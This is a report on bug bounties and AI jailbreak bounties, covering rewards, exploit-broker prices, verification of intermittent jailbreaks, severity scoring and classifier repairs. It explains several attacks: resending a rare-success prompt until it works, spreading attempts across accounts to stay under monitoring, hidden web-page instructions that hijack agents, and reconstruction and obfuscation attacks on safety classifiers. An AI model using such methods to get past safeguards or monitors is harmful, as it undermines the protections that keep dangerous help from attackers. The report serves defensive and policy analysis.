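Secrecy also leaves newcomers with fewer reports to learn from. Hunters rated restrictive disclosure rules and non-disclosure agreements as a fairly minor difficulty, with a worth of 0.041, compared with 0.130 for companies that reply slowly or not at all. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument that a small group of participants lets it answer quickly. But 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from other people's published reports, and hunters rated access to such reports among the most useful things a platform offers. They can work happily for a company that publishes nothing as long as others publish enough to learn from. Jailbreak bounties for dangerous biology almost entirely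 forbid publication, so newcomers have to learn from academic papers, contests or jailbreaks that people post online.

### What exploit brokers offer

People who find serious software flaws can also sell them to exploit brokers, whose published prices are far above most bounties. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiled the price lists that were public in early 2026. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, competes with the brokers through its Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the vendors. It therefore has a stake in how people see the brokers, but the prices come from the brokers' own lists.

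Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, lists a price of $5 million to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone that needs no action from the victim. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported a higher maximum of $9 million, for attacks that arrive by text message. Crowdfense's top price in 2019 was $3 million. Zerodium, an American broker and the first to publish a full price list, closed in 2025.

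Apple has moved furthest towards the brokers' prices, doubling its top award to $2 million for attacks that achieve similar goals to commercial spyware. *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* quotes the announcement as saying that bonuses can take the total above $5 million.

| Target | Bounty or contest | Crowdfense | Zerodium, last known |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, complete attack | Apple: $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | $5 million to $7 million | $2 million |
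| Chrome on a desktop, complete attack | Google: $250,000 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Home router | Zero Day Initiative's Pwn2Own contest: $3,000 to $25,000 | $50,000 | — |

The Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised even more. SecurityWeek reported that it offered $20 million for attacks on phones when Zerodium's highest listed price was $2.5 million and Crowdfense's was $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, suggested that those rivals' lists were outdated and that they were probably paying more. Bloomingbit reports that in 2025 Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a complete attack on the messaging service Telegram and up to $500,000 for flaws in Apple's iOS 26, and that it sells only to Russian companies and government bodies.

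A price list shows the most a broker says it might pay, and sellers can receive far less. In one known case, Peter Williams, a former employee of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of the company's exploits to a Russian broker. When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, it said the firm had paid him "millions of dollars" in cryptocurrency between 2022 and 2025, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). If he received $5 million for eight exploits, for illustration, each would have brought $625,000, far below the advertised maximum. However, someone selling stolen goods is in a poor position to bargain, and the exploits may not have been the most expensive kind.

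### Why a broker's price is the wrong yardstick

Crowdfense's published offer for an attack on Chrome is six times Google's. The two companies are buying different things, so the gap alone doesn't show that Google underpays.

Customers of the broker Crowdfense want an attack they can use. Security Affairs quotes its offer as covering complete attacks or "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", with partial ones priced in proportion. An attack stays valuable as long as the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, which RAND's study of zero-days found can be years. For example, if a government would pay $1 million for each year of access to a target's phone and expects an attack to last five years (both figures are invented), the attack is worth up to $5 million to that government. A vendor pays a bounty in order to fix the flaw, and once it is fixed, the attack is worth nothing as a weapon.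 TrendAI likewise says that brokers pay a premium "precisely because the vulnerability remains secret and weaponizable".

Brokers and vendors differ less than it first appears in how ready for use an exploit must be. Like brokers, Apple requires a working exploit for its stated rewards, and Google pays its highest Chrome rewards for demonstrations that break out of the sandbox. At the top of the market, then, brokers mainly buy two things that vendors don't, exclusivity and silence. Lower down, vendors buy many flaws that brokers would have no use for. Apple may pay $1,000 for an issue with little effect on real users, and most flaws in one company's website have no broker price.

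A hunter who reports a flaw to Google can take the money openly, claim the credit and, usually after a few months, write about the work. A hunter who sells to a broker gives up the credit, may never learn who used the attack or against whom, and would now risk breaking US sanctions if the broker is Operation Zero. Hunters who care about these things will accept less money from the vendor. A vendor only has to pay enough to keep such people looking for flaws. Google paid out $17.1 million in 2025, which suggests there are plenty of them.

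This defence explains why a lower price can be sensible, but an unscrupulous hunter with a finished attack still faces a gap of more than a million dollars. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, has suggested that such calculations affect ordinary bounties as well. Stolen social media logins sell for little on criminal markets, so people who find flaws in social networks may as well report them, whereas a flaw in a bank's systems is easier to turn into cash. Sridhar and Ng did find that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside finance, retail, health care and government, but they acknowledge that financial companies may simply be harder to break into.

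### Jailbreak rewards beside OpenAI's security rewards

OpenAI offers more for a universal jailbreak than for most critical security flaws. Its $172,000 maximum for a security flaw is more than three times the $50,000 it offers for a universal jailbreak and nearly five times Anthropic's $35,000. But according to Help Net Security, that maximum is only for an exceptional critical flaw, which has a base reward of up to $100,000 plus bonuses. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT has a base reward of up to $30,000.

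The two offers differ more in how they treat repeat contributors. In its security programme, OpenAI pays larger bonuses to regular contributors through five loyalty tiers, multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports, and sets aside extra money for people who test new features. It also applied its higher rates to reports awaiting payment and paid the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Its announcement of the higher jailbreak reward offered none of this. A skilled hunter who wants a dependable income would find the security programme more attractive even if the top prizes were equal.

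Google paid over $890,000 through its AI bug bounty programme in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, although the programme excludes jailbreaks. At one invitation-only event in Tokyo, people hunting for AI bugs filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, or about $5,700 a report. Many of them presumably have skills that would also be useful for attacking safeguards, but Google pays them for flaws that are more clearly defined and offer a better chance of success.

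### About $15 an hour, for almost nobody

Anthropic's public test in February 2025 is the best opportunity to work out what jailbreaking pays by the hour. HackerOne reports that 339 people took part over a week, and that four teams shared $55,000. It doesn't report how long they worked, but one estimate puts their combined effort at about 3,700 hours. On that basis:

$55,000 ÷ 3,700 hours ≈ $15 an hour

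The average participant would have spent 11 hours and earned $162, but the hours are uncertain. Participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, or about one every 44 seconds over the estimated time. That is very quick for someone writing prompts and reading the answers, so either some people automated their attempts or the estimate is too low. If an interaction took two minutes on average, the total would be 10,000 hours and the pay about $5.50 an hour.

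Hardly anyone earned the average. The four winning teams may have done well. For example, a team that won the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak after 100 hours of work would have made $200 an hour. Almost everyone else earned nothing. Pay was more uneven than in the software survey, in which most hunters earned something over a year.

People may have accepted these odds because money wasn't their main motive. The earliest participants started before there were any prizes. The test was also short, public and open to anyone, and people could talk about it. The private programmes have none of these attractions, so pay probably matters more to their participants.

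As a hypothetical example, if participants in a private programme needed a combined 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak, a $50,000 reward would come to about $13.50 an hour for the average participant. Someone ten times as productive as the average could expect about $135 an hour, which might be worth an expert's time. To offer the average participant $100 an hour, the company would have to pay $370,000. A $50,000 reward can thus attract people who are confident that they are much better than the rest, but it gives everyone else little financial reason to persist.

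Even an expert tester who expects to earn $135 an hour on average may work for 200 hours and receive nothing, whereas a consulting job pays for every hour. Seven of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought pay should reflect effort as well as results. Google's retainers do this for software bugs. A developer could do the same for jailbreaks by paying selected outsiders for their time and adding a large prize for success. The developer would then also know how many hours they had worked.

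### Fame, free publication and rival buyers

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it and get immediate attention, which no bounty under a non-disclosure agreement can offer. They also don't have to apply, wait for a verdict or accept a company's view of what the method is worth.

The bounty hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues ranked reputation low, but they had already chosen to work for bounties. Someone who cares mostly about being known for breaking chatbots would be less likely to appear in such a sample, so the survey may understate how strongly fame competes with pay. Strangers can also understand and enjoy a jailbreak more easily than most software bugs, because a screenshot of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer needs less explanation than a flaw in the way a browser manages memory.

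In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny claimed to be withholding a universal jailbreak. The claim is unverified. It would be easy to make without having such a method, and proving it publicly would reveal at least part of the method. If it is true, a capable attacker chose to keep the jailbreak rather than submit it for a reward of up to $50,000. Outsiders can't tell whether a higher reward or the freedom to publish would have changed that decision.

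Other people report jailbreaks without a reward. The Amazon researchers whose findings led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Claude Fable 5 were doing their jobs, and Amazon had its own reasons for wanting the model to be safe. Academic researchers need publications more than prizes, and an agreement never to publish without permission would defeat the purpose of their work. Raising the reward from $35,000 to $100,000 on the same terms might not make it more attractive to either group.

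AI developers face little price competition from other legal buyers of jailbreaks. Mozilla's 0DIN pays far less for a jailbreak than the developers do, and Gray Swan's contest spreads its money over many prizes. Both may appeal to people who don't meet a developer's entry requirements or don't want to look for jailbreaks involving biological weapons. They may also train some people who later apply to the developers' programmes.

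### Little sign of a black market in jailbreaks

Criminal resale is the competitor to bounties that would worry developers most, but there is little evidence of it. Crowdfense's price list, as TrendAI reproduces it, covers phones, desktop computers, routers and business software, but no AI models. No broker is known to publish a price for a jailbreak as Crowdfense does for an iPhone attack, and no case comparable to Williams's has established what a criminal buyer paid. Jailbreaks may still be sold, since small private sales would leave little trace, and Williams's trade also left little until a court case exposed it.

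Such a market may be small, at least for methods rather than services. A jailbreak is often a piece of text or a technique that the buyer can copy and resell at once. The seller can't easily prove that it works without showing it, and the developer of a hosted model may block it the next day without telling anyone. The buyer also has alternatives, such as a downloadable model with weaker safeguards, whereas a government that wants to get into a particular iPhone needs an attack that works on that phone.

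These problems are smaller for a seller who keeps the jailbreak secret and charges customers to put their questions to the model. This arrangement would suit routine crime such as fraud or malicious software, which has many customers. It would suit biological weapons much less, because there are few buyers, the penalties are severe and neither side could safely trust the other. Developers therefore probably have few criminal competitors for biological weapons jailbreaks, which their largest jailbreak rewards cover. Anthropic has announced no reward for its cyber jailbreak channel, where paying criminal customers are far more plausible.

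If Stamos is right that hackers report flaws when the vendor pays more than criminals would, even a modest bounty should buy most biology jailbreaks that their finders are willing to sell. But someone who wants the answers to build a weapon would defeat their own purpose by handing the method to Anthropic for $35,000. The bounty can stop that person only if somebody else, working for the money or the challenge, finds the same weakness first.

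## Can a failure that happens only sometimes be judged and paid for fairly?

Before a company pays for a flaw, somebody has to check that it is real, new and serious. At Elastic, a search software company, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. The engineer reads the claim, works out whether the behaviour is a flaw or an intended feature, scores its severity and often builds a copy of the system to test the attack. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the company received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Handling them all by hand would have taken 695 to 1,390 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Analysts spend most of their time on reports that Elastic eventually closes as informative or not applicable.

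Sending a report takes far less work than checking one, especially now that language models can write convincing reports. The database company Turso estimated that a junk report took about a minute to send and hours for its staff to handle, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* Turso closed its bounty in May 2026.

### Machine-written reports in 2026

The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019 it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the programme and paid researchers over $100,000. More than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, blamed machine-written junk, worse reports from humans, and people who tried harder to exaggerate a finding than to help fix it. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he wanted to remove the incentive to submit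 "made up lies". Curl was unusual at that point, as HackerOne's figures for other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

Other programmes soon made similar decisions. In March, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, while it reconsidered how to encourage people to fix flaws as well as find them. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about the supply chain for this software and has promised an update on the paused part in the first quarter of 2027.

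Later events at curl make it harder to blame the bounty for poor reports. Reports fell after the bounty ended, and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne without offering any reward. Submissions then rose to more than one a day, about double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI. Asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl's figures show that people will send a project record numbers of reports without being paid, but they can't separate the effect of ending payments from that of better tools, because the two changes came within weeks of each other.

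Good reports also create more work than bad ones, because someone has to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg described the flood of reports as a threat to his team's health. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Under the policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, it has asked people since 26 October to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly.

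Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the third quarter of 2026 was the busiest on record across the whole platform, 130% above a year earlier and 22% above the second quarter. People must now verify their identity before submitting to a paid programme. AI agents process close to half of all reports and close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Lee also says that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but he doesn't give the share of reports that are valid, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth consists of real flaws.

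Elastic says its AI triage system costs roughly $2 a report and agrees with the company's engineers 85% of the time. The system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If engineers reject a similar share, a program that rejected every report would agree with them about 70% of the time, so the 85% is less impressive than it sounds. In a sample of 300 past reports, engineers had rejected nearly a third of those the system would have accepted. Elastic still leaves the final decision on every report to a person.

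Junk reports also hurt researchers with genuine findings. Shubham Shah, chief research officer at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, told IT Brew that such reports delay companies in learning about serious flaws and may make skilled hackers less willing to take part.

### Software verdicts involve judgement too

curl's staff can read every line of the code that a report concerns, and they still find some cases hard to classify. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the project says that about 43% of the reports it received earlier in the year described "just a bug", meaning a real mistake that isn't a security vulnerability. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then changed his mind and called it an ordinary bug, according to his weekly note of 18 April 2026.

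Severity causes further disputes because the reward usually depends on it. Elastic found that analysts using CVSS commonly underestimate the access an attacker would need, or rate the damage at its theoretical maximum. Its AI triage system sometimes copied the severity the researcher claimed. In the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, a software maintainer complains that triage now often means explaining to an AI that the behaviour it reported is outside what the software is supposed to protect against.

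Software companies can at least demand evidence that is hard to fake. In April 2026, Google told Chrome and Android researchers that the best reports contain only a reproducer (a small demonstration that triggers the flaw) and the files needed to check it. Automated bug hunters rely on similar evidence. The security company XBOW built one that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributes the tool's success to deterministic validation, which checks a finding with a test that has a fixed answer instead of having a language model judge it (NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*). For example, a tester might put a secret file on a server and see whether the attack retrieves it.

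A jailbreak is harder to check than a software bug because it produces an answer that a person or another model has to read and assess. The same prompt may also produce a refusal next time.

### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer from a chatbot once in every 1,000 attempts on average. The chance that it works at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

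An attacker who writes a program to resend the prompt therefore has a better than even chance of success. An employee who tries it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing only refusals. The employee would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If a prompt works half the time, five attempts are enough for a 97% chance.

A rule requiring success half the time would reject the 1-in-1,000 prompt and would judge prompts near the threshold partly by chance. If staff tried each prompt ten times and paid for those that worked at least five times, a prompt with a true success rate of 50% would fail 38% of the time. One with a true rate of 40%, which shouldn't qualify, would pass 37% of the time. With 100 attempts and a requirement of 50 successes, the 40% prompt would pass only about 3% of the time, so a company that wants to be fair has to run many more trials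 than it needs to see a jailbreak work once.

Running the trials is probably easy for an AI developer, which can resend a prompt to its own model thousands of times, while Elastic has to set up a fresh copy of its software for each flaw it wants to reproduce. Deciding which of the thousands of answers are harmful takes the developer more work than running the trials.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

To qualify for OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, an attack that uses planted text to hijack another person's AI agent must work "at least 50% of the time". This rule doesn't cover jailbreaks, because the programme excludes them.

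OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the figure. The programme's detailed rules, quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, are more flexible. OpenAI may accept a probabilistic exploit if its impact is still high, but the researcher has to show it is not "a one-off fluke".

A single successful jailbreak may be a fluke. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 different prompts once each, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working. There is a 63% chance that at least one will work, but a successful prompt would be no better than the others. If the researcher submits only that success, the company can't tell whether it is paying for a method or for luck. A reproducibility rule deals with this problem, and a high threshold also saves staff time because they can dismiss a weak claim after a few tries.

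The forum post calls a required success rate of 50% "far too high of a burden", mainly because a terrorist group trying to build a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak. It argues that a company should require a much lower rate, or perhaps just one success, and that even rare failures are useful for research and deserve a reward.

The terrorist example concerns jailbreaks, which the rule doesn't cover, but the objection works well for planted text. An attacker with many potential victims doesn't need an attack that works reliably on any one of them. If 10,000 people's agents read a web page containing hidden instructions that work 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 agents, yet the attack falls far short of OpenAI's threshold. Even at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the attacker would hijack about ten.

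One success is unlikely to be enough for someone building a weapon, who would need answers to many questions. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, getting ten answers would take 10,000 attempts on average, and the attacker would have to recognise which answers were correct. Each failed attempt would also give the developer another chance to notice the pattern and close the account.

This suggests that a developer could set a better threshold by estimating how many attempts an attacker can make before its monitoring intervenes, and paying for any method likely to succeed within that number. For example, if the developer usually closed an account after 100 suspicious attempts, a prompt that worked once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding per account, and an attacker with ten accounts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would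 then have to estimate how many accounts an attacker could plausibly open. That is difficult, but the resulting threshold would reflect the actual danger, unlike a flat 50%.

The company could also replace the cut-off with a sliding scale, paying in full for a method that usually works and less for one that works once in 100 attempts. A researcher whose prompt worked 49% of the time would then earn only slightly less than one whose prompt worked 51% of the time. The company would need a complete log from the researcher, including failures, to check that the reported success wasn't a rare one picked from many failed attempts.

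The Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports when the forum post appeared, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but it was also possible that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in about three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The comparison is probably unfair to the safety programme, because OpenAI announced it only in March 2026 and the six rewards may cover just a few months.

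### Question lists and who marks the answers

Developers mostly judge entries to their jailbreak bounties by a set of questions, such as the ten in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), rather than by a required success rate.

Chance still matters in an exam. Suppose a method gets a satisfactory answer to any one question 90% of the time, independently of the others. It answers all ten questions in a single pass only 35% of the time. With five questions, the number OpenAI used for GPT-5.5, it succeeds 59% of the time. If participants may try each question up to three times, it answers all ten 99% of the time. Allowing retries can therefore make more difference than halving the number of questions.

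Someone then has to mark the answers against a rubric, a list of what a satisfactory answer must contain. For a chemical synthesis, the rubric might give a point for each correct step and set a pass mark. A developer can hardly publish a rubric for biological weapons, because it would contain the information that the safeguards exist to withhold. Participants therefore can't check their marks or know exactly how close they are to winning.

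It isn't obvious whether a confident but wrong answer should count. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, so a wrong one would presumably earn little. The forum post argues that developers should reward cases where a model tries to help with an obviously very harmful request, even if the information is inaccurate. That makes sense for a company that wants to repair its safeguards, since they failed even if the answer was wrong, but less sense for one that wants to measure how much real help an attacker could get.

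Automatic marking, which Anthropic used in its public test in February 2025, lets a company handle far more attempts than its staff could read, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes at that scale. If an automatic marker had checked all of that test's interactions, of which there were at least 300,000, and wrongly passed one failed answer in 1,000, it would have reported about 300 false wins. A stricter marker would reject more genuine wins. Participants also have an incentive to look for harmless answers that the marker will pass. A developer therefore needs people to check the claimed wins, and in biology those people must know the dangerous material well.

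The developer makes the final decision in its own bounty, and a rejected participant in a confidential programme can't ask the public to judge. curl handled this differently even when it paid for reports. Stenberg wants the project to publish every submission, including incorrect ones, after dealing with it, so anyone can compare verdicts. The forum post recommends that AI developers publish real examples of accepted and rejected submissions, with the reasons and payments. For a biology bounty, a developer could publish the number of questions answered, the number of attempts, the verdict and the payment without revealing a prompt or an answer. Participants could then see whether it treated similar cases alike.

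### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July 2026, is a more open attempt to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed it after a jailbreak led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a scoring system from Mozilla's 0DIN, inspired by CVSS, that scores jailbreak methods on their severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

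An assessor using Anthropic's scale goes through the following steps:

1. **Score the capability gain over existing tools.** The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the score is 0, the assessment stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.
2. **Score the breadth.** A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
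3. **Score the ease of weaponisation.** The assessor assumes that the attacker already has the method and considers how much effort, and how much skill with language models, a working attack would still take.
4. **Score the discoverability.** A public method gets the full score, and one that is very hard to find or still confidential gets 0.
5. **Add the scores.** The total gives a provisional level, which is none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.
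6. **Consider raising the level.** Anthropic may do this if, for example, one of the outputs is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another unresolved weakness. It may not lower the level.

In two of Anthropic's examples, described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0. The second rates CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials contain the same material.

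None of the four scores directly measures how often a jailbreak works, but reliability affects the capability gain score. Anthropic lowers that score if a method produces many outputs, only some of them work, and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. This is more sensible than a fixed percentage, because a low success rate matters much less to an attacker who can recognise a success. Someone who wants code that breaks into a program could automatically run 1,000 attempts against a test copy and keep the one that works, without any human judgement. Someone who wants a method for growing a pathogen can't test 1,000 answers without a laboratory and a great deal of skill. A 1-in-1,000 jailbreak could therefore be nearly as useful as a reliable one in cybersecurity and almost useless in biology.

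Anthropic could also raise a jailbreak's level solely because it produced something exceptional, even if the method is unreliable. An example would be a narrow jailbreak that worked once and revealed a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.

### Why the Log4Shell score falls

The capability score explains why, in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same discovery is severe in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 today. The model does the same thing both times, but public tools have caught up, so the level "changes because the baseline moved".

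This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would cause problems in a bounty. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in March that would rate CJS-3 at the time, and in May another company releases a model that can do the same things without a jailbreak. If Anthropic assesses the report in June, it may rate the jailbreak at 0. A fair programme would have to use the baseline from the day of the report, or a slow assessment could cost the researcher the whole reward.

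The moving baseline also makes the severity levels a poor measure of Anthropic's safeguards. If public tools improve quickly, the average severity of reported jailbreaks may fall from one year to the next even though the safeguards are just as easy to break. To measure its safeguards, a developer would need to record separately how long each jailbreak took to find and how often it worked.

The ban on lowering a level stops Anthropic from calculating CJS-3 and then announcing CJS-2, but it doesn't stop the company from scoring a report too low in the first place. The four scores involve judgement, and a decision that an attacker gains nothing new ends the assessment immediately. Anthropic had already argued that the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension exposed no unusual capability. If it assessed the same report on its own scale, that argument would lead to a very low level, possibly 0.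 Outsiders can test such a verdict only if the company names the other tools it used for comparison, as it did in that case. Requiring this would do more to keep the scoring honest than the ban does.

### What the scale has in common with CVSS

CVSS and CJS both turn answers to set questions into a severity level, so that people at different organisations can discuss a flaw in the same terms. The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when the flaw becomes well known. Log4Shell, for example, still has the maximum score of 10. The CJS level depends on what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, and therefore on how good other available tools are.

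Scoring severity with set questions hasn't ended disagreements in software. Ubuntu's listing and Google's own scale put the same Chrome flaw in different severity classes, and curl discourages using CVSS scores in its records. A jailbreak assessor has a harder task than a CVSS analyst because the capability score requires up-to-date knowledge of every scanner, public exploit and rival model. Two honest assessors who know different tools could easily assign different levels.

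Anthropic still describes its scale as an early draft, and the industry's Frontier Model Forum has since released the first version of a shared framework. Anthropic hasn't tied any reward to the CJS levels, whereas GitLab uses CVSS to calculate what it pays. Copying GitLab would create a perverse incentive, because a jailbreak scores higher for discoverability if it is already public. A researcher who kept a method confidential, as bounty rules require, would receive a lower level and less money than one whose method had leaked. To pay by severity, a company would have to leave discoverability out of the calculation or reward researchers for finding something that other people would probably miss.

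## Do the repairs made after a report hold?

After paying for a report, a software company still has to repair the flaw. An engineer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the mistake, and the company sends it to users in a new version. This can be slow. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days for stable versions, and users who put off updating stay exposed for longer. A patch can also protect too narrowly, as curl's larger memory buffer did.

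A good software patch lasts because the same code handles the same input the same way every time. A jailbreak repair has to keep working against new variations of the attack and on new models, without blocking harmless requests.

### Retraining the model or the classifier

Developers mostly repair jailbreaks by training, and they can train either the model or the safety classifier that guards it.

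To retrain the model, a developer trains it on examples of the jailbreak paired with refusals, adjusting its weights until it refuses similar prompts. The same weights produce every other answer, so the developer has to check that nothing else has become worse. Retraining also tends to make bad answers rarer without ruling them out. Anthropic's synthetic test of its first classifiers included many of the most effective known attacks, and the model's own training stopped only 14% of the attacks in the test.

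A developer can retrain and replace a classifier without changing the model or releasing a new one, because the classifier is usually smaller than the model and has only one job. When a new threat appears, Anthropic staff can also update the written list that the company's classifiers learn from and generate new training conversations.

A few jailbreaks can be fixed without training. Anthropic found that ordinary bugs in the systems around its classifiers could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. Engineers can find and patch these bugs as they would in any other software, so this is the only kind of jailbreak for which a software bug bounty is a close comparison.

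### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers could train a defence on just one reported jailbreak. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, had noticed that attackers often broke published defences within hours. They proposed that developers get better at reacting to attacks instead of trying to build a perfect defence.

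They took six known jailbreak methods and three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, each guarded by a classifier that read the user's input. The repair went like this:

1. Give the system one successful example of each method.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy in the example and write imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per method.
3. Train the classifier on the examples, the imitations and a large number of ordinary conversations, so that it doesn't simply learn to block everything.
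4. Set the classifier's blocking threshold to keep refusals at the same rate as before.
5. Attack the repaired system with new prompts.

After the repair, new prompts that used the same six methods succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The researchers had also prepared altered versions of each method, to imitate attackers who adapt, and these succeeded about 1/15 as often as before. The altered versions therefore kept roughly 16 times as large a share of their earlier success.

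When the team trained the classifier on the reported examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. They also tried a simpler repair, having a language model write text filters to catch the reported prompts. After one example of each method, the filters cut the success rate of the reported methods by a factor of more than 15, but they did considerably worse against the variants.

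The experiment was easier for the defender than real attacks would be, because Peng and colleagues wrote the variants in advance and nobody studied the repaired classifier to find a way round it. They warn that attackers who know how the repairs work might do that. Rapid repair also depends on learning about a jailbreak before it does much harm, and they suggest bounties as one way to learn sooner. They think the approach suits misuse that takes a long series of requests better than misuse where one answer could be catastrophic.

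Peng later helped build Anthropic's second generation of classifiers. Anthropic had said in February 2025 that outside its public test it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. It left them unchanged during the test to give participants a fixed target.

### From the first classifiers to the second

The first generation used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and neither had access to the other's text. Further testing found two broad classes of attack that exploited this. A reconstruction attack spreads harmful material across pieces that look harmless separately. An obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, so a classifier that checks only the answer may not recognise it as harmful.

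Both ways of getting past the classifiers make the model's answers noticeably worse. When Anthropic tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, the model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Anthropic was not much reassured, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

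The information needed to recognise disguised output is in the question, so more training examples would have been a poor fix. Anthropic instead dropped the output classifier and let the input classifier keep reading while the model wrote its answer, so that one system checked the whole exchange. This needed no special training. In tests by human attackers, the rate of serious flaws fell by more than half, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

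The next two designs needed less computing power. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a classifier that takes very little computing power and works from the calculations the model did while writing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two make the final judgement together.

Anthropic compared the four designs by counting serious flaws, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

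| Design | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (first generation) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe (second generation) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

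The clearest gain is that the second generation needs less compute. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute used to run the model, down from 23.7%.

The table shows that refusals on production traffic fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured in 2025 on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

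Limited evidence suggests that the newer designs are more robust than the first generation. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. At the first generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have found three or four. If attempts are independent, a system no better than the first generation would still show one flaw or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight flaws in nearly a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate.

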